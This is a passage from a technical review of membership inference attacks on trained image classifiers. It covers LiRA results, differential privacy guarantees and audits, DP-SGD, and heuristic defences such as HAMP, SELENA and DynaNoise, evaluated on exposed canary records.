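The 95% bar is based on the idea of plausible deniability. If an attacker is wrong often enough, anyone the attacker accuses can claim to be one of the mistakes. That matters if the attacker has to prove something, for example in court, but the employer in the hospital example doesn't. If the employer thought there was a 1% chance that the employee was in the HIV dataset and the attack raises it to 50%, the employee may lose a promotion, and being able to deny it afterwards is little help. Jebreel et al. similarly concede in their experimental paper that moderately precise results can still give an attacker leads to investigate.

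The 10% prior is also a choice. The review calls it conservative because members are often much rarer among the people an attacker might test. But the prior depends on what the attacker already knows about the target. Someone testing random people from a city may start with far less than 10%, and the attack can be useless to them. Someone who knows that the target was a patient at the hospital that trained the model, in the right year, may start with more than 50%, and the same attack can be nearly conclusive for them.

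The demand for certainty leads the review to the "membership paradox". If a training set leaves out part of the population, the target can claim that the matching record is someone else's, and if it includes everyone, there is no membership left to infer. The denial is convincing when the attacker knows only a few facts, such as age and postcode, but much less so when the attacker has the full record, as LiRA requires, because no other patient has, for example, the same chest X-ray. Membership in a dataset of HIV patients also reveals the diagnosis even if the dataset doesn't include every HIV patient.

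Aerni and colleagues argue that privacy should be measured for each individual rather than averaged over a population, because a person whose record leaks gains nothing from the safety of everyone else's. They illustrate this with a contrived "name and shame" model, which outputs 1 if one particular person was in its training data and 0 otherwise. That person has no privacy, yet over a dataset of 50,000 records, an attack's TPR can exceed its FPR by at most 1/50,000. Adding more people makes the model look even safer.

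Real models show a milder version of the same pattern. In the CIFAR-10 experiment where LiRA's TPR was 4% on average and 99.9% for the most exposed image, the 500 most exposed images together had a TPR of 63%, at an FPR of 0.1%. The most exposed images included a boat on land and people labeled as a truck.

Those models were trained without the stronger regularization, but the reruns of the regularized recipe suggest that it leaves some images exposed too. At an intended FPR of 0.001%, each run contained about 120 images that the attack identified as training members for at least half of the 128 models trained on them, and for none of the 128 models trained without them. The average TPR of 0.2% does not reveal this group.

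However, the images in the group change a lot from run to run, and two runs shared only about 48 of them. One likely reason is that every target in a run shares nearly the same shadow models. If those models give a poor estimate of how much the confidence on an image varies, the attack will make the same mistake on that image 128 times. Some of the 120 may therefore be in the group by chance. To find out how many, researchers would have to use thousands of regularized models to measure the exposure of single images, as Aerni and colleagues did with ordinary models.

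This evidence is consistent with the finding that regularization helps. A well-regularized model leaks so little about most people in its training set that an outsider who claims that someone is a member would usually be wrong when members are rare. But the evidence weakens the review's argument for relaxing protection in medicine on that basis. Jebreel and colleagues argue that the models most vulnerable to attack are the least fit for sensitive uses, but their experiments include no medical data. On the skin images that Knolle and colleagues studied, the more accurate models were also more vulnerable, despite measures to limit overfitting.

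## What does differential privacy guarantee, and do other defences help?

A well-regularized model leaks little about most people in its training set, but its developer cannot guarantee that any particular person is safe. Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2006, limits how well any attack can succeed against each person, including attacks not yet invented. It usually reduces the model's accuracy, so researchers have also proposed many defences without proven guarantees.

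### A limit on every attack

Differential privacy is a property of a training algorithm, not of one finished model, and the algorithm has to use randomness. Take two datasets that differ only in one patient's record. The algorithm is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set E of possible models,

Pr(model in E | trained with the record) ≤ e^ε × Pr(model in E | trained without it) + δ

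and the same holds with the two datasets swapped. The datasets are fixed, so the probabilities come only from the algorithm's randomness. The smaller ε and δ are, the less any one record can change what the algorithm produces.

To get a limit on attacks, let E be the set of models on which a given attacker would answer "member". The probability on the left is then the attack's TPR for this record, and the one on the right is its FPR:

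TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR + δ

Swapping the datasets and using the models on which the attacker answers "non-member" gives a matching limit:

1 − FPR ≤ e^ε × (1 − TPR) + δ

The second limit stops an attacker from confidently ruling people out as members of the training set, which is what the LOSS attack does best. *A Statistical Framework for Differential Privacy* (Wasserman and Zhou, 2008) proved the first limit for δ = 0. *Gaussian Differential Privacy* (Dong, Roth and Su, 2019) adapts that result to any δ and shows that the two limits together are equivalent to the definition of differential privacy.

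The derivation assumes nothing about the attacker, who may have the model's weights and every other training record. Jebreel and colleagues' doubts about how much real attackers know therefore don't weaken the guarantee.

The term δ allows for rare failures. An algorithm that published one randomly chosen patient's full record would satisfy the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 1/n, where n is the number of patients, so δ should be far smaller than 1/n.

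The table gives the highest TPR that any attack can reach when δ is close to zero. The last column gives the highest probability that a record is a member after the attack answers "member", if the attacker initially put that probability at 1%. *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022) contains a similar table in a discussion of the 2020 US census.

| ε | TPR at 10% FPR | TPR at 0.1% FPR | TPR at 0.001% FPR | Probability of membership, from 1% |
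|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 0.27% | 0.0027% | 2.7% |
| 2 | 74% | 0.74% | 0.0074% | 6.9% |
| 4 | 98% | 5.5% | 0.055% | 36% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 99.97% | 3.0% | 97% |

With ε = 1, an employer who thought there was a 1% chance that the employee was in the HIV dataset could never raise that estimate above 2.7% by attacking the model. With ε = 8, the guarantee permits an almost perfect attack at a false-positive rate (FPR) of 0.1%, but at an FPR of 0.001% an attack can identify at most 3% of members. Checking a guarantee of this size therefore requires measuring attacks at very low FPRs.

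The guarantee applies to one record, and many people have several. Dong and colleagues show how it weakens for a group of records. Under pure differential privacy (δ = 0), the ε for k records is k times as large. In the mammogram data that Knolle and colleagues attacked, the average woman has about 18 images, so an ε of 1 per image could mean an ε of 18 for her, which is almost no protection. The developer can avoid this by applying the definition to whole patients instead of single images.

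### From an attack to a lower bound on ε

The same inequality, solved for ε, converts an attack's results into a lower bound:

ε ≥ ln((TPR − δ) / FPR)

Balanced accuracy gives a bound too. If δ is zero, no attack can have a balanced accuracy above e^ε/(1 + e^ε), which is 73% for ε = 1. Here are the bounds from LiRA's results on CIFAR-10:

| Measure | Result | Smallest ε that allows it |
|---|---|---|
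| Balanced accuracy | 63.8% | 0.57 |
| TPR at 0.1% FPR | 8.4% | 4.4 |
| TPR at 0.001% FPR | 2.2% | 7.7 |

The attack's balanced accuracy looks compatible with a strong guarantee. The last row gives a lower bound on ε of ln(2,200), or about 7.7, but it rests on only two or three false positives. If the FPR is 0.0029%, the upper end of the confidence interval for two false positives, the bound falls to 6.6. The bound also requires a threshold fixed in advance, whereas Carlini and colleagues chose theirs using the target's own scores.

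The lower bound on ε is still valid when the records are pooled, because an inequality that holds for every record also holds for the averages. But pooling makes the bound weaker. In the experiment Aerni and colleagues ran with 20,000 models, the average TPR of 4% at an FPR of 0.1% requires an ε of at least 3.7, while the TPR of 99.9% for the most exposed image requires at least 6.9.

Carlini and colleagues' models had no guarantee to contradict. For an algorithm that does claim one, the calculation becomes a privacy audit:

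1. The auditor picks a record that should be easy to detect, known as a canary, and fixes an attack and a threshold.
2. The auditor trains many models with the canary and many without it, and counts the attack's correct and false accusations.
3. The auditor takes the lower confidence limit of the TPR and the upper limit of the FPR and calculates the bound on ε.

*Adversary Instantiation* (2021) uses attacks to find lower bounds on ε for differentially private training. If such a bound exceeds the claimed ε, the proof or the code is probably wrong. If it is far below, the guarantee may be loose or the attack may be weak, and the result alone doesn't show which.

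The number of models trained limits how large an ε an audit can confirm. With 1,000 models trained with the canary and 1,000 without, the FPR of a perfect attack could still be 0.3%, so the lower bound on ε cannot exceed about 5.8. Confirming an ε of 8 takes around 9,000 models without the canary. Newer methods instead insert many canaries into a single training run. Jälkö and colleagues cite work showing that the reliability of these one-run audits is fundamentally limited, and note that real records may be more or less exposed than the canaries.

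### The whole curve

A single pair of ε and δ is a rough summary, because an algorithm satisfies many pairs. Dong and colleagues replace it with a trade-off curve. For every FPR, the curve gives the guaranteed minimum share of members that any attack must miss. It is the ROC curve of the best possible attack, flipped vertically.

One family of these curves has a simple meaning. An algorithm is μ-Gaussian differentially private if detecting a record is at least as hard as deciding, from one draw, whether a number came from a bell curve centered at 0 or one centered at μ, both with a standard deviation of 1. The limit on any attack is then:

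TPR ≤ Φ(μ − z), where z is the value that a standard bell curve exceeds with probability FPR

Dong and colleagues call μ = 0.5 reasonably private, μ = 1 borderline and μ = 3 basically non-private. At an FPR of 0.1%, these values allow TPRs of up to 0.5%, 1.8% and 46%.

Reporting only one (ε, δ) pair can make an algorithm look less private than it is. An algorithm with μ = 1 has an ε of about 4.4 at δ = 0.00001, by Dong and colleagues' conversion formula. A reader who has only that pair would calculate a maximum TPR of 8% at an FPR of 0.1%, more than four times the true limit of 1.8%. Standard accounting software can compute the curve for a whole training run, according to *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning* (2025), so developers could publish the curve instead.

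### Training with clipped gradients and noise

Most differentially private neural networks come from DP-SGD, a modified form of ordinary training that Martín Abadi and colleagues described in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (2016). Each step goes as follows:

1. The algorithm computes a separate gradient for every record in the batch. The gradient is the direction and size of the weight change that the record calls for.
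2. If a gradient is longer than a fixed limit C, the algorithm shortens it to length C.
3. It adds up the shortened gradients and adds random noise from a bell curve with standard deviation σC, where σ is the noise multiplier.
4. It divides by the batch size and changes the weights accordingly.

Suppose a batch has 100 patients, 99 with gradients of length 1 and one with a gradient of length 50 because a clerk entered the stay incorrectly. In ordinary training, that patient could move the average gradient by 0.5. If each gradient is clipped to a maximum length of C = 1, no patient can move the average by more than 0.01. *How to DP-fy ML* (2023) explains that the algorithm has to clip before averaging, because if one patient dominates the average, shortening it doesn't change that. Computing a separate gradient for each record is also the slowest part of the method.

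Each training step uses the data again, so the privacy loss accumulates. The simplest accounting adds up the ε of every step, and the total quickly becomes too large to give a useful guarantee. Abadi and colleagues devised a tighter method, the moments accountant, which can prove an ε below 10 for the same algorithm.

### Why a little noise stops LiRA

Carlini and colleagues trained small CIFAR-10 networks with DP-SGD and attacked them with LiRA. The table gives the networks' test accuracy.

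| Noise multiplier | C = 10 | C = 5 | C = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (clipping only) | 84.0% | 78.5% | 61.3% |
| 0.2 | 73.9% | 77.1% | 62.8% |
| 0.8 | 36.9% | 43.3% | 61.3% |

Clipping gradients without adding noise weakened LiRA considerably, although it provides no formal privacy guarantee. At the larger clipping limits, adding a very small amount of noise made the attack no better than chance. However, the proven ε for training with so little noise is too large to give a meaningful guarantee.

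The gap seems to arise because the analysis of DP-SGD, which Aerni and colleagues note is tight in the worst case, covers attackers much stronger than LiRA. For example, an attacker might see the noisy sum from one training step and know the gradients of all the other records in the batch. If the canary's gradient has length C and the noise multiplier is 0.2, including the canary shifts the sum by five standard deviations of the noise. This attacker would have a TPR of about 97% at an FPR of 0.1% after a single step, and training has thousands of steps.

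LiRA uses only the final model's probabilities. By the end of training, later steps have partly overwritten a record's early influence, and the gradient of an ordinary image is probably well below the clipping limit once the network classifies the image correctly. The guarantee must also hold for every dataset and every record, including ones built to be detected.

Another possible explanation is that the attack is weak. No known attack on the final model of DP-SGD beats LiRA, but a better one may exist. Carlini and colleagues also measured the TPR over all images, which hides the few most exposed ones. Their networks trained with noise were not very accurate either. Aerni and colleagues later tested more accurate DP-SGD models on exposed records, alongside competing defences.

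### Testing defenses on the most exposed records

Aerni and colleagues argue that published tests of heuristic defences, which have no privacy proof, share three faults. The tests average over all records, they use attacks that aren't adapted to the defence, and they compare the defence with a poor version of DP-SGD. None of the five evaluations they examined included a DP-SGD model with more than 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

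Aerni and colleagues tested the defenses on 500 canaries, which are records designed to be about as exposed as the most exposed image. For ordinary training, they chose images with random wrong labels. The canaries should not resemble one another, because 500 pictures of boats on land, for example, would teach the model that boats can be on land, making each picture less exposed.

They trained 64 models per defense, with each canary in half of them and the other 49,500 images in all of them, and attacked each model using the other 63 as shadow models. Where possible, they tuned each defense for the best privacy at a test accuracy of at least 88%. They tested these defenses:

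- HAMP trains the model to be less confident and, when someone queries it, replaces its probabilities with random ones in the same order.
- RelaxLoss raises the training loss again whenever it falls below a set level.
- SELENA trains 25 models on overlapping parts of the data. A final model then learns each record's label from those models that did not train on that record.
- Data-free distillation trains a final model only on synthetic images, which a generator produces with the help of a model trained on the real ones.
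- Self-supervised learning trains most of the network on images without labels, then fits one last layer with labels. SimCLR and MoCo are two such methods.

The table gives the TPR at an FPR of 0.1%, first for standard LiRA on randomly chosen images and then for the adapted attack on canaries.

| Training method | Test accuracy | LiRA, random images | Adapted attack, canaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 94.5% | 13.4% | 100% |
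| HAMP | 88.3% | 2.1% | 28.5% |
| RelaxLoss | 88.9% | 2.2% | 74.1% |
| SELENA | 93.1% | 6.8% | 52.7% |
| Data-free distillation | 92.4% | 1.3% | 72.2% |
| Self-supervised, SimCLR | 88.2% | 5.8% | 40.6% |
| Self-supervised, MoCo | 88.4% | 2.0% | 65.0% |
| DP-SGD, medium accuracy | 88.3% | 0.7% | 2.7% |
| DP-SGD, high accuracy | 91.1% | 2.2% | 9.5% |
| DP-SGD, very high accuracy | 91.9% | 4.8% | 63.2% |

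Data-free distillation appears to be the best heuristic defense when tested on random images, but it is the second worst when tested on canaries. Although the final model is never trained on a real image, it still learns wrong labels that the first model memorized.

SELENA fails because a record can leak through the labels that SELENA gives to similar records. Its developers proved that querying the ensemble about a record leaks nothing about that record, because only models that never trained on it answer. But suppose a bird mislabeled "airplane" has a near-duplicate in the training set. Some of the models that label the near-duplicate have trained on the mislabeled bird, and they pass its label on. Mislabeled canaries alone gave a TPR of 13.8%. When Aerni and colleagues gave each canary a duplicate, the TPR rose to 52.7%, although the duplicate was in the training set only half the time.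 With the duplicate always present, the TPR was 99.7%. They found a few such pairs in the real CIFAR-10 data. Differential privacy limits this indirect leakage too, because its definition covers every effect that a record has on the model.

The self-supervised models barely learned wrong labels, so Aerni and colleagues used ImageNet photographs of unrelated objects as canaries instead. Their attack measured how similar the network's internal features were for two altered versions of the same image, because training makes those features more alike for members.

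DP-SGD protected canaries much better than these defenses. At about 88% accuracy, it exposed a tenth as many canaries as HAMP, the best heuristic defense. Its high-accuracy version exposed less than a fifth as many as SELENA or data-free distillation, though both of these were more accurate. The DP-SGD models used recent improvements, such as training on eight altered versions of each image. Their formal guarantees were too weak to be meaningful, with an ε of about 3,600 for the medium-accuracy version and 180 million for the high-accuracy one. Aerni and colleagues therefore treat DP-SGD here as another heuristic defense, and the best of them.

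The comparison favors DP-SGD in some ways. The attack on the self-supervised models used the network's internal features, which an outsider normally can't see, while the attack on DP-SGD used only the final outputs. Every other defense either was tested with an attack or canary aimed at its particular weakness or leaked badly without one. All the tests used a single dataset. Still, most of the differences are too large for these limitations to reverse the ranking.

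DP-SGD without outside data seems unable to exceed about 92% accuracy. The last version was less than a point more accurate than the previous one, and its TPR on canaries jumped to 63%. Based on Feldman's argument about rare types, some of this leak may be unavoidable. Pretraining on public data might ease the conflict between accuracy and privacy, as it did against ordinary attacks, but Aerni and colleagues excluded it.

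### Hiding the confidence

A developer who can't retrain a model can still change what it returns. MemGuard, a 2019 defense, adds noise to the model's outputs to confuse a neural network trained to recognize members. Song and Mittal got around it, but their test measured average accuracy. In 2021, Carlini and colleagues listed as an open question whether such defenses would stop an attacker from confidently identifying a few people.

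Aerni and colleagues' results for HAMP, which also hides the probabilities, suggest that hiding them does not prevent membership inference. The defense kept LiRA's TPR on random images at 2.1%, but an attack that checked only whether the model correctly classified 18 shifted and flipped versions of each image found almost three times as many members. For the most exposed records, the predicted class alone reveals a lot about membership. If a model classifies a ship mislabeled "frog" as a frog, it has probably trained on that picture, and hiding the probabilities does not change the prediction.

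Adversarial regularization (2018) acts during training instead. A second network learns to recognize members from the classifier's outputs, and training penalizes the classifier for that network's success. Since the penalty depends on average success, memorizing a few unusual records hardly raises it. Aerni and colleagues left out both this defense and MemGuard because earlier researchers had already circumvented them.

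Forough and Haddadi (2025), in *Dynamic Probabilistic Noise Injection for Membership Inference Defense*, propose adding more noise to confident answers, which tend to reveal the most. Their defense, DynaNoise, works in three steps:

1. It computes the entropy H of the model's probabilities and a sensitivity score R = 1 − H/log k, where k is the number of classes.
2. It adds noise with variance σ₀²(1 + λR) to the raw scores behind the probabilities, where σ₀² and λ are settings that the developer chooses.
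3. It divides the noisy scores by a constant T greater than 1, the temperature, and converts them back to probabilities, which makes every answer less confident.

For the employee in the hospital example, the entropy is 0.33 and the maximum for three classes is 1.10, so R is 0.70. With λ = 1, the noise variance would be 1.7 times the minimum.

Forough and Haddadi compared DynaNoise with earlier defences on several datasets. The table shows some of their CIFAR-10 results. It reports attack accuracy on members and non-members, where guessing would give 50%.

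| Defense | Model accuracy | Fixed confidence threshold | LiRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.8% | 61.2% | 61.0% |
| Adversarial regularization | 75.7% | 55.2% | 58.4% |
| MemGuard | 78.8% | 59.5% | 58.9% |
| HAMP | 74.2% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| DynaNoise | 78.1% | 50.1% | 53.4% |

Forough and Haddadi did not report results at low false-positive rates, so these figures are only weak evidence of privacy there. HAMP scores a perfect 50.0% here, yet Aerni and colleagues identified 28.5% of the canaries in HAMP models at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

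The attacks were also weak. The confidence attack labels a record a member if its highest probability is above 0.9. A defense that pushes nearly all probabilities below 0.9 makes this attack label nearly every record a non-member, which gives about 50% accuracy, but an attacker who knew about the defense would lower the threshold. Changing the temperature reduced attack success more than changing the noise did. The version of LiRA used five shadow models trained without the defense and pooled their losses instead of fitting separate distributions for each record, which removes most of LiRA's advantage over a single threshold.

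Forough and Haddadi acknowledge that the defense does not address attacks that use only the predicted class, and that an attacker who repeats a query can average out the noise. Averaging a hundred answers reduces the noise to a tenth. They suggest returning the same noisy answer to identical queries or limiting the number of queries per record. LiRA already queries several slightly altered versions of each image, so a developer would also have to recognize queries that are similar but not identical.
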